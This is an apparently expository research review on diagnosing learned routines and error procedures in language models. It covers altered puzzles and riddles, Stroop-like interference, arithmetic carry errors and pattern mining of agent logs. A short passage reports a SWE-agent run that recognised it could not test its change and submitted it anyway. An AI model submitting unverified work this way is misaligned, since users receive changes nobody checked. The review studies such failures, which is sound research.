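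When the models wrote out their reasoning, they averaged three steps on the shortcut problems whether or not they were given the longer ones first. The earlier practice therefore does not explain why they used three steps instead of one, which Haq and colleagues interpret as a mental set. Accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.66 for both Llama models after the longer problems and stayed at 0.66 for GPT-4o. Each condition had only six problems, so the gain amounts to one more correct answer for each Llama model.

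### Well-known problems with one condition changed

A model can also acquire a mental set in training, where it may have seen a popular problem and its solution many times. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested this with 84 mathematics problems and 80 logic puzzles, altered so that the usual solution no longer applied. In one famous puzzle, a pair of rabbits breeds and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary and returned to the usual sequence. Jang and colleagues call this behaviour reasoning rigidity.

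One rival explanation is that the model misread the problem. To check, Jang and colleagues had another model read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judge whether they reflected the altered conditions. They then calculated accuracy using only the responses that passed. The table shows the puzzle results for the four models whose reasoning can be switched on or off.

| Model | Noticed the conditions, reasoning off | Noticed the conditions, reasoning on | Correct if noticed, reasoning off | Correct if noticed, reasoning on |
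|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84% | 96% | 74% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% | 97% | 74% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 94% | 70% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 80% | 80% | 66% |

With reasoning on, the two Qwen models noticed the altered conditions more often but solved only about half as many of the puzzles as with it off, so misreading is a poor explanation for their failures. The check isn't perfect, because a model can repeat a condition without understanding it. Reasoning did not have the same effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

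The model may also reasonably take the change for a typing error. People who ask about breeding rabbits usually do want the Fibonacci sequence. One model was told that its puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but it treated the statement as a typing error and fell back on the usual solution. Jang and colleagues tested this explanation on the mathematics problems by adding a hint that the text contained no typing errors and must be followed. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the altered competition problems without the hint and 38% to 45% with it, depending on which of three versions was used. The margins of error were about 7 or 8 points. Suspected typing errors may therefore explain some of the failures, but most of the failures remained when the hint was added.

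Lack of skill evidently doesn't explain all of Qwen3-32B's failures on the altered problems, because it solved more of them when its reasoning was turned off or cut short than when it could reason at length. It solved 45% with reasoning off, and 54% when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 2,000 tokens and made it answer. The same limit cut its accuracy on the original problems from 75% to 31%, so shorter reasoning does not improve accuracy in general.

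Jang and colleagues also measured how far the old solution had entered the reasoning. They scored how similar in meaning each paragraph of the reasoning was to a solution to the original problem and to a solution to the altered one. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. Accuracy held up until the ratio reached about 0.4, then fell sharply. In the reasoning models, contamination tended to grow as the reasoning went on, so long reasoning did not mean that the model was moving away from the familiar solution.

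All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

### Texts that only look like riddles

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models with 30 pairs of short texts. Each pair has a real riddle and an altered version of it. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick to explain because Monday is the day after Sunday.

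Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every text ten times. They got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. They had looked for a trick in 90.8% of their errors on the altered texts. A group of 100 people showed the opposite pattern, getting 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones right. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually correctly treated the altered texts as needing no trick, while each of the other models used one on more than a third of them.

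Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, since any of these models can work out which day follows Sunday. Memory seems to matter more. Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each real riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the real version and the less likely to solve the altered one.

This would be expected if the familiar text triggers a stored answer. But a misquotation by the user is also a more plausible reading when the riddle is familiar, and the prompt did not say that the wording was deliberate. Telling the model that it was, as Jang and colleagues did, would help separate the two explanations. Asking the model, in a copy of the conversation, which day the cowboy left would also help.

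Fascendini and colleagues discuss a related objection, that looking for a trick is rational because nearly every text that looks like a riddle contains one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether this text called for one. Their reply seems right for detecting a routine, because training is likely to produce routines that work in most cases, so a test has to include the exceptions.

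The reversed scores make the comparison with people look more informative than it is. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants had no stored answer to resist. Each person also saw three real and three altered texts in one sitting, and could learn from them that some had no trick. The models saw each text in a separate request. The human scores do show that the altered texts have a plain answer that most readers can find.

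None of the nine models used extended reasoning, so the study cannot show whether the rigidity that Jang and colleagues found in reasoning models from early 2025 persists in those from 2026.

### The Stroop task in text

Testing for a learned routine with an altered problem requires a famous original. The Stroop task, which the psychologist J. Ridley Stroop described in 1935, instead uses a response that nearly every literate person has practised. In this standard example of interference, people see a colour word, such as "red", in coloured ink and have to name the ink's colour. They are slower and make more mistakes when the word and the ink conflict, because reading the word competes with naming the colour.

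Text models can't see ink colour, so *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 models with public weights a word and a written colour label, and asked them to report the label and ignore the word. The table compares their accuracy with that of people in an earlier study of the ordinary task, which uses coloured ink.

| | Word and colour agree | Word and colour conflict | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
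| 54 language models | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.371 |
| People | 0.976 | 0.925 | 0.051 |

When the two conflicted, the models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. Most of the errors were therefore the kind that interference from the word would produce.

The effect was much smaller in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters. On average, their accuracy dropped by only 0.043 more than people's did, with an uncertainty range of −0.031 to 0.142, so they may be no more prone to interference than people. Only three of the nine had a larger drop than people did. However, Hou and colleagues found no reliable trend with size across all the models, and they did not test closed models such as Claude or GPT.

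Some models may not have understood the task. Hou and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 51 models that did better than chance when the word and colour agreed, and the excess over people was still 0.348. But they point out that a model can pass this check by reading the word, because the word and the label are the same. A better check would use neutral words, such as "table" with the label "blue". A model that answers "blue" there, but answers "red" when the word is "red", can report the label and fails only when the word names a different colour.

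It is also unclear which response is the practised one for a text model. People have had far more practice reading words than naming ink colours, but the model receives both the word and the label as text. A useful control would reverse the instruction and ask the model to report the word and ignore the label. If the model makes just as many mistakes, it probably has trouble choosing between two pieces of text, and there would be no reason to think reading the word is an especially strong habit.

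### Interference behind a correct answer

A familiar association can affect a model without changing its answer. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) measured this by giving familiar words temporary meanings. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor" under that definition. The right answer is "forest", and the familiar association is "hospital". A control prompt replaces "doctor" with a word that has only weak associations, such as "class", but is otherwise identical.

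The score for each prompt is

S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. Interference is the score with the neutral word minus the score with "doctor". For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, the score was 16.78 with "class" and 8.03 with "doctor", so the interference was 8.75. The right answer was still far ahead. "Forest" was about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital", but it had been about 19 million times as probable with the neutral word. A test of accuracy would have shown no difference.

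Wang tested 11 models with up to 9 billion parameters. All of them showed interference on average, from 1.31 to 2.71 on this scale. For three of the four kinds of redefinition, interference was greater when the model more strongly preferred the familiar answer without any redefinition. The exception was defining a word as its opposite, such as "small" as "big".

The neutral word controls for skill, since the model has to apply the same definition in both prompts. Wang's results also count against the idea that the models took the definition for a mistake. An odd definition is least surprising in a game, yet interference was greatest when the prompt presented the definition as a game rule (3.15) and smallest when it presented it as a technical convention (1.75). This evidence is only suggestive, because the prompts also differed in other wording.

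The same method could be used on the coding agent. Suppose that in one project the command "test" publishes the website, the command "verify" runs the tests, and the project's instructions explain this. An agent that runs "test" after correcting a comment has published an unfinished site. The researcher could ask a copy of the agent what "test" does, to rule out misreading. The researcher could also add to the instructions that the names are deliberate, to rule out the possibility that the agent thought they were a mistake. A third version of the project would call the commands "alpha" and "beta". If the agent chooses correctly there but still runs "test" in the original project, and the copy describes the command correctly, the familiar name is the most likely cause. If the probabilities the agent assigns to each command are available, the researcher could also check whether the name makes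 the wrong command more likely even in runs where the agent chooses the right one.

### Adding a second task

If a practised response takes little effort, a second task should leave it largely intact and make it more likely to replace a response that needs thought. For example, a driver who is talking can follow the usual route home but may miss the turning for an errand.

Emura and Sugawara (2026) tested this in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* with sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender". A reader who relies on what usually happens, rather than on the grammar, will think the bartender blended the cocktail. In the dual task, they placed sums between the words, and the model had to solve them before answering a question about the sentence.

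The sums also clutter the text, so in another control, the noisy single task, the model saw the same mixture of words and sums but was told to ignore the sums. The measure of reliance on plausibility is accuracy on plausible sentences minus accuracy on implausible ones. The effect of the second task is this gap in the dual task minus the gap in the noisy single task.

For GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, the gap was larger in the dual task than in either of the others, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% accuracy in every task. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 did about equally badly in the noisy and dual tasks, so the clutter alone can explain their mistakes. All seven models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. For people, the gap was 0.064 in the dual task and 0.035 in the noisy one, an effect of 0.029, but only 14 of the 33 participants remained after screening,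 too few for a statistical test.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested two newer models on counting identical items, alone and alongside a second task. They measured the longest sequence a model could usually count exactly, which was 89 items for Claude Sonnet 5 in one standard format. When Claude Sonnet 5 also had to follow a chain of references, this length fell to 0.67 of its usual value, and the drop appeared in all five repetitions. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the length fell to 0.81 of its usual value when the model also had to apply a rule to a grid, but this was not clearly different from the 0.91 it reached with an equally long text and no rule to apply. A simpler rule seemed to lower the length by about a third in single runs, but the effect disappeared over five repetitions.

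Counting therefore doesn't behave like an effortless process in Claude Sonnet 5, at least alongside that task. Dai and Fan caution that they can't tell from their results whether the interference comes from competition for a shared resource or from something else.

*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) compared several second tasks in five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the main task.

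| Main task | No second task | Remembering three words | Counting a keyword | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Following a chain of statements | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Analogies | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Remembering three words had no effect on mathematics, but this doesn't show that the models do mathematics automatically. A person has to keep the words in working memory, which holds only a small amount of information, whereas a model can look them up in the prompt. The models in Emura and Sugawara's study could likewise finish the sums before answering the question, so they may never have done two things at once.

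The word "load" therefore needs a different meaning for a language model. Gupta and colleagues distinguish intrinsic load, from the difficulty of the task, from extraneous load, which comes from how the prompt presents it. For example, when they shuffled the statements of several mathematics problems together, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%, a much larger drop than any second task caused. A fall in accuracy may mean that the model has lost track of which information belongs together, rather than that it has filled a limited store.

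The kind of error an agent makes is more informative than the overall drop in performance. A coding agent given a second task might forget steps at random, or it might skip deciding which tests an edit needs and run the full suite every time. Only the latter would suggest that a routine had taken over. The control should again be a prompt that includes the same extra text but doesn't ask the agent to do anything with it.

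### Word associations with and without reasoning

Psychologists also use the Implicit Association Test to look for automatic associations between groups of people and stereotypes. People sort words with two keys, and the test measures whether they sort faster when, say, female names share a key with words about family rather than words about careers. People often show such a difference even if they reject the stereotype when asked.

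Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted the test to models by replacing speed with choice. The prompt lists words, and the model writes one of two group labels after each. For a list of school subjects and the labels "girl" and "boy", the bias score is

bias = share of the "girl" subjects that are humanities + share of the "boy" subjects that are sciences − 1

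The score is 1 if the model follows the stereotype completely, 0 if there is no association and −1 if it reverses the stereotype. In one typical response, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five humanities and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities. The score for that response was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43.

Bai and colleagues found biases on 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models from 2023 and 2024. The models included GPT-4, which had shown little or no bias on ordinary tests. On one such test, it correctly replied 98% of the time that it had too little information to answer.

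But the word-association test has no right answer. A model that must write "girl" or "boy" after "physics" may reasonably guess that the user wants the usual association, and its score would then reflect how it interpreted the request. One could test this by allowing the answer "neither", or by stating that the labels are unrelated to the words. Bai and colleagues instead looked for the same stereotypes in decisions. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend a candidate with a typically white name for an executive job and one with a typically Black name for a secretarial job, which is harder to explain as a guess about what the user wants.

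If these associations are automatic, reasoning before answering might override them. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the test on 15 of the stereotypes with models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
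| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning greatly reduced bias in Claude Opus 4.1 but barely changed it in Gemini or Llama. Llama had no reasoning setting, so Apsel and Jones told it to think step by step. The OpenAI result is harder to interpret because GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models whose training may differ in ways that affect bias.

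Apsel and Jones then tested associations that have nothing to do with social groups. "Cause" is a neutral word, but it often appears near bad things such as damage and illness, while "restore" tends to appear near good ones such as peace and health. They found no corresponding reduction in these associations when models reasoned, which suggests that reasoning does not weaken learned associations in general. More likely, it gives some models a chance to recognise a stereotype and avoid it, as they were trained to. A low score with reasoning on could then mean that the model still has the association but has corrected for it.

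Reasoning had opposite effects in different tests. It reduced stereotyped answers in Claude Opus 4.1, but it led the two Qwen models back to the usual solutions of altered puzzles. Written reasoning can itself follow a pattern learned in training, so the answers a system gives after reasoning aren't necessarily less habitual. Researchers should therefore test a system both with and without reasoning.

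## What do errors reveal about the procedure in use?

A mistake can help identify the procedure an agent used, because it may be one that only some procedures would make. Suppose the coding agent has to choose which tests to run after an edit. It might pick the tests whose names match the edited file, or trace which parts of the program use the changed code. After most edits both methods pick the same tests, so a correct choice doesn't show which method the agent used. But if a change to the date-formatting file breaks the invoices, an agent that goes by names will run the date tests and miss the problem.

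Arithmetic is convenient for studying what errors reveal about a procedure, because the right answer is known and researchers can work out in advance which wrong answer a faulty procedure would give.

### Faulty rules in children's subtraction

In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton inferred the faulty rules behind pupils' subtraction mistakes from the answers alone. Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, explains that they called such a rule a "bug", after computer program faults that are often harmless but give the same wrong answer whenever a certain condition arises.

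One common bug is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. For 143 − 28, a pupil with this bug takes 3 from 8 instead of borrowing, and gets 125 rather than 115. But a pupil who borrows correctly for the units and then forgets to reduce the 4 also gets 125. The table shows the answers these two bugs and a third would give. The third bug and the problem 15300 − 9522 come from *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977), an earlier report on the same work.

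| Rule | 148 − 23 | 143 − 28 | 15300 − 9522 | 108 − 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct borrowing | 125 | 115 | 5778 | 69 |
| Smaller digit from larger | 125 | 125 | 14222 | 131 |
| Borrows without reducing the next column | 125 | 125 | 16888 | 179 |
| Smaller digit from larger, but treats a leading 10 as one digit | 125 | 125 | 14222 | 71 |

The first problem needs no borrowing, so all four rules give the right answer. A wrong answer to the second reveals a bug, but the three bugs give three different answers only on the last problem.

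The 1977 report also describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of the school year that his arithmetic was random. When a column added up to more than 9, he wrote down the carry and dropped the other digit. For 2975 + 1828 he wrote 3191, keeping only the 1 from 5 + 8 = 13 and the 1 from 9 + 8 = 17. The sum came from a word problem, and his teacher, who saw only the answer, concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. He made the same mistake in multiplication, writing only the 4 from 8 × 6 = 48. An error that recurs in different tasks suggests that the tasks share a faulty step.

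Brown and Burton checked their list of bugs against a 15-problem test taken by 1,325 pupils. More than 20% of the answer sheets matched one of the bugs exactly, and about another 20% came close. The analysis identified 107 pupils who could not borrow from a zero and so failed all six problems that required it. Their score of 60% alone would have shown only that they were rather weak at subtraction.

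In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) accept the diagnosis of a bug only if it predicts which problems the pupil will get wrong and the digits of the pupil's answers across the whole test. They distinguish bugs from slips, in which a pupil does something unintended.

Many children's subtraction errors don't match any known bug. Orey and Burton (1992) report in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that programs for diagnosing these errors failed with about half of the children they analysed. A child's bugs can also change. Brown and VanLehn proposed that a pupil who reaches an impossible step, such as taking 1 from a 0, improvises a way round it. VanLehn reports in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that a later study confirmed the theory's surprising prediction that one bug can replace another within a short time. A pupil who makes different mistakes on two tests may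 therefore have followed a rule on both.

### How language models get long sums wrong

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) diagnosed language models' errors in a similar way. They asked each model to add two random numbers of equal length and write only the answer, using 100 pairs at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer, and most models made some mistakes by 20 digits. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro when it was allowed to run code. It usually calculated the sum with a short program, and made mistakes only when it didn't use the program or copied the result wrongly.

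Most errors were of two kinds. In one kind, misalignment, the model's answer looks as if one of the numbers had shifted sideways. For example, the correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011. Shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a sum shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would meet this criterion about 0.002% of the time.

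A close-carry error happens when a column totals 9 or 10, including any carry into it, and the model wrongly carries a 1 from the 9 or fails to carry from the 10. In 10 + 19, the units total 9, so answering 39 instead of 29 is a close-carry error. In 11 + 19, the units total 10, so answering 20 instead of 30 is also one. Bie and colleagues checked whether the first wrong digit from the left fit this pattern. A random wrong digit would fit only about 2% of the time, because about a fifth of columns total 9 or 10, and only one of the nine possible wrong digits would fit in those cases.

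| Model | Errors that fit either kind | More common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Close carry |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Misalignment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | Misalignment |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) write in *Close enough?* that commercial models have improved at arithmetic and often use tools for larger calculations, but still make mistakes.

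GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. The software that splits text into tokens for GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so 123456 becomes 123 and 456, while 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. The model therefore did worse when the last token was short. The rate of misalignment errors followed the same three-digit pattern in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also seem to group digits in threes, but not in the Gemini and Gemma models, which seem to read digits one at a time. When the models misaligned two numbers, the most common shift was three places for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 and one place for Gemini and Gemma.

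Someone adding column by column should not find nine digits easier than eight, so this pattern suggests that some models work with whole tokens at some stage. The comparison covers only a few models, which differ in many other ways. Models that read single digits also made more misalignment errors overall, so long tokens may help if they are all the same length. A 2024 experiment by Singh and Strouse, which Bie and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence. GPT-4's accuracy improved when separators were added to numbers to group the digits from the right.

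### Wrong rules and random slips

A pupil with a bug goes wrong every time the faulty step comes up. Close-carry errors in language models look more like slips. Bie and colleagues propose that a model has a fixed probability *p* of getting each close carry wrong, regardless of how it handled the others. If a sum has *n* close carries and nothing else goes wrong, the chance of a correct answer is

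(1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that handles 98% of close carries correctly would still get the wrong answer on about a quarter of sums that contain 15 of them. If errors are independent, the chance of handling all 15 correctly is 0.98^15, or about 0.74.

The test of the proposal used sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits. The chance of an error at each close carry, *p*, was chosen to match each model's error rate on these sums, so agreement with the overall error rate was not evidence for the proposal. The evidence had to come from where the first error fell. If errors are independent, the chance that the first error comes after exactly *i* correct close carries is *p*(1 − *p*)^*i*. For *p* = 0.02, this falls only from 2% at the first close carry to 1.5% at the fifteenth.

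The observed error positions were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, so their errors are not fully independent. Even so, a model that usually carries correctly has not learned a false rule about carrying, and its errors show which step is unreliable.

### Inferring a hidden carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, inferred from a model's wrong digits which carry it had used, then looked for evidence of that carry in the activations. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers.

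Each digit of a sum depends on the total of its column and the carry from the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column totals 14 and the units column carries 1, so the tens digit is 5. If the model has added the tens column correctly, it must have missed the carry if it writes 4, or carried 2 instead of 1 if it writes 6.

This inference fails if the model got the column total wrong. Wen and colleagues therefore trained a probe to read the column total from the activations and tested it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The probe was correct 89% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. In most cases the model evidently had the right column total even when it wrote the wrong digit, but a minority of errors probably began with a wrong column total.

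The errors also clustered where a small change in the numbers to the right would change the carry. Wen and colleagues define the carry potential, Φ, as the amount arriving from all the columns to the right. For the hundreds column in the example, it is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, and the correct carry is the whole-number part, 1. They propose that the model has only a noisy estimate of Φ. If δ is the fractional part of Φ and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the chance of a wrong carry is

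Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is more than *z* standard deviations above its mean. The best fit gave a σ of about 0.05. At Φ = 1.05, the formula then predicts an error about 16% of the time, because the estimate can easily fall below 1. At Φ = 1.51 it predicts practically none. The formula accounted for 80% of the variation in error rates between different values of Φ. The estimated noise rose to 0.12 when the model added four numbers and 0.25 when it added five.

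Wen and colleagues then altered the model's activations. In one set of cases the model correctly wrote 4 after a carry of 1, and in another it correctly wrote 5 after a carry of 2. Pushing the final layer's activations from the first group towards those of the second changed a 4 into a 5, and cases near the boundary needed a smaller push. This is weaker evidence for a hidden carry than it seems, because the two groups also differ in the digit the model was about to write, and the push may have changed that digit without changing any carry.

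Another experiment compared the reliability of the column total and the carry. Digits recalculated from probe readings of both were correct 86.7% of the time. Replacing the carry reading with the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while replacing the column total reading with the true total raised it only to 90.5%. The carry was therefore less reliable, at least as read by the probes.

### Carry errors without long addition

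Bie and colleagues found that close-carry errors were much more common than other carrying errors. This suggests that a model that makes them may not be performing long addition and sometimes getting a carry wrong, since we would expect someone who forgets to carry in long addition to do so about as often when a column totals 15 as when it totals 10.

A noisy estimate explains this better, because totals of 9 and 10 lie on either side of the point where the carry changes, while 15 is far from it. An estimate doesn't require working through the columns from right to left, and the model writes the leftmost digit first anyway. Claude 3.5 Haiku also relied partly on an estimate to add 36 and 59, and Bie and colleagues cite research on Llama models in which several imperfect mechanisms contributed to the same sum. Errors that fit long addition therefore do not show that the model is running it,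 although columns and carries are a convenient way to describe them.

### Multiplication errors that stay odd or even

Bolton and colleagues tested whether the noisy-estimate account also works for multiplication, using 16,991 problems and five small models, and found that it does not. For products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the formula predicted error rates less accurately than a single average would have.

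When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit and the correct one were usually both odd or both even. For 47 × 36 = 1692, for example, an answer of 1672 would fit this pattern and 1682 would not. Of the model's 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7% fitted. Random guessing would give 44.4%, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits fit.

Missing a carry of 1 would turn an odd digit into an even one, so it cannot be the usual cause of these errors. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value, but they have not yet looked inside the model to check. In the leftmost columns of the largest products, most errors were off by one instead.

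Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference between models. Qwen3.5-0.8B was slightly more accurate than Qwen3.5-2B (60.8% against 56.4%), yet only 69.5% of its wrong tens digits fitted the pattern. For Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B, the share that fitted was close to chance, but these models solved so few problems (25.0% and 28.8%) that they may have been nearly guessing on the harder ones.

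### Answers that are common in text

Errors can also show the influence of training on text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks with a fixed rule, where likelihood should not matter. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it reversed the order of a series of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

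Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places through the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something that "was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the letters had moved 13 places, a popular version of the cipher. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A person who shifted each letter and occasionally slipped would produce misspelt words. A fluent sentence with a different meaning suggests that the model filled in likely text where its decoding failed.

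Counting gave an even larger difference. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30, but 17% of the time when there were 29. The usual explanation is that 30 appears more often in text. Bayes' rule shows how this could produce the error. As an invented example, suppose a list of 29 letters gives evidence favouring 29 over 30 by 4 to 1, but 30 is ten times as common in text. The combined odds then favour the wrong answer, 30, by 2.5 to 1.

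However, 30 is also a round number, and a model that estimated the length and rounded it would make the same mistake. One could separate the two explanations by testing lists whose length is close to a number that is common but not round, such as 24. If the model often answers 24 for a list of 23, rounding is a poor explanation.

Training a model to reason reduced these effects but did not remove them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show* (2024), a follow-up study, found that OpenAI's o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the tests but showed the same overall patterns. Both GPT-4 and o1 are now old, so the size of these effects may differ in current models.

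### Whether two systems fail on the same problems

The diagnoses so far began with a guess about the procedure. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) describes error consistency, a measure that doesn't need one. It measures whether two systems given the same problems fail on the same ones more often than they would by chance.

Observed agreement is the share of problems that both systems get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated, the agreement expected by chance is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Error consistency is then

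κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each system is 90% accurate. Two unrelated systems would then agree on 82% of problems by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), because both are usually right. If they agree on 94%, κ is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. Out of 100 problems, each system gets 10 wrong, and 7 of those are the same problems, compared with 1 expected by chance.

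Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen image-recognition networks on altered pictures, such as line drawings and silhouettes. The networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were. For two of the three kinds of altered picture, the networks' errors overlapped with people's about as much as expected by chance (κ close to zero), which suggests that networks and people recognised the objects in different ways.

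Two systems can have a high κ and still use different procedures. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different steps but always produce the same result. Geirhos and colleagues do regard similar errors as necessary for a shared procedure. But if two copies of a model each slipped at random on equally difficult sums, they would tend to fail on different ones, and κ would be near zero even though their procedures were identical. A researcher can check for random slips by running one system twice and measuring how consistent the two runs are.

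The measure also doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. Two pupils who both get 15300 − 9522 wrong count as agreeing, even if one writes 14222 and the other 16888. Counting how often two systems give the same wrong answer is a better test of whether they share a procedure, provided the problem allows many different wrong answers.

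## How can routines be found in records of what agents do?

To design most of the tests so far, someone first had to guess the routine, such as an agent rerunning its tests out of habit or a pupil taking the smaller digit from the larger. But an agent that works for hours leaves a long record of searches, edits and commands, which may contain routines that nobody thought to look for. To find them, analysts label each action, count the sequences that recur and compare the counts with what chance would produce. They then have to check whether a sequence also appears where the task doesn't call for it.

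### Labelling the actions

Raw logs rarely repeat exactly, because file names and search terms differ from one task to the next. Analysts can make them comparable by giving similar actions the same label, so that opening a date-formatting file and opening an invoice file both become "read a file". The choice of labels limits what an analyst can find. If saving a comment and saving a code change both count as "edit", counting cannot show whether the agent treats them differently. But if every file gets its own label, hardly any sequence will occur twice.

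Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, used researchers' descriptions of agents to build a general set of labels, with 10 broad actions, such as planning, retrieving and reflecting, and 46 narrower ones. They applied these labels to SWE-agent, a software-engineering agent whose developers had sorted its commands by purpose, such as finding the right file, editing and submitting. The new labels also covered what the agent wrote between commands. In one failed run, the agent wrote that it would be prudent to test its change, said it could not run the necessary server, and submitted the change anyway. Labels for commands alone would have recorded only an edit and a submission.

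Gao and colleagues then looked in 32 runs for the same pattern, in which the agent recognises a limit to what it can check and then submits. It appeared in 4 of the 16 failed runs and 1 of the 16 successful ones. If the pattern were unrelated to failure, a gap at least that large in that direction would still occur about one time in six. The pattern also may not be a routine, since an agent that cannot run a test may have no better option than to submit.

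### How often a sequence would occur by chance

Suppose an agent has five possible actions (search, read, edit, test and explain) and picks among them independently and with equal probability. The probability that four consecutive actions are search, read, edit, test is (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625. A log of 1,003 actions contains 1,000 overlapping windows of four, so we should expect the sequence to appear 1.6 times on average. If it appears 40 times, it needs an explanation other than chance.

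That comparison exaggerates how unusual the sequence is. An analyst who searches all 625 possible sequences and reports the most common one will find one that occurs about seven times by chance. Forty is still far more than that, but some actions are also more common than others. If edits and tests each make up 40% of the log, we should expect edit, test, edit, test about 26 times in 1,000 windows, which makes 40 much less striking. Shuffling the actions within each run many times gives a baseline that preserves how often each action occurs. The windows also overlap, so an agent that gets stuck and repeats one command 43 times adds 40 identical windows. Counting how many separate runs contain the sequence helps avoid this problem.

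A sequence can pass all these checks and still not be a routine. An agent has to find a file before it can edit it, and it makes little sense to test a change before making it. An agent that planned every task from scratch would therefore produce search, read, edit, test far more often than the 1.6 times in 1,000 expected by chance. A count well above chance rules out only random ordering, which was already unlikely.

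### Common sequences that are not routines

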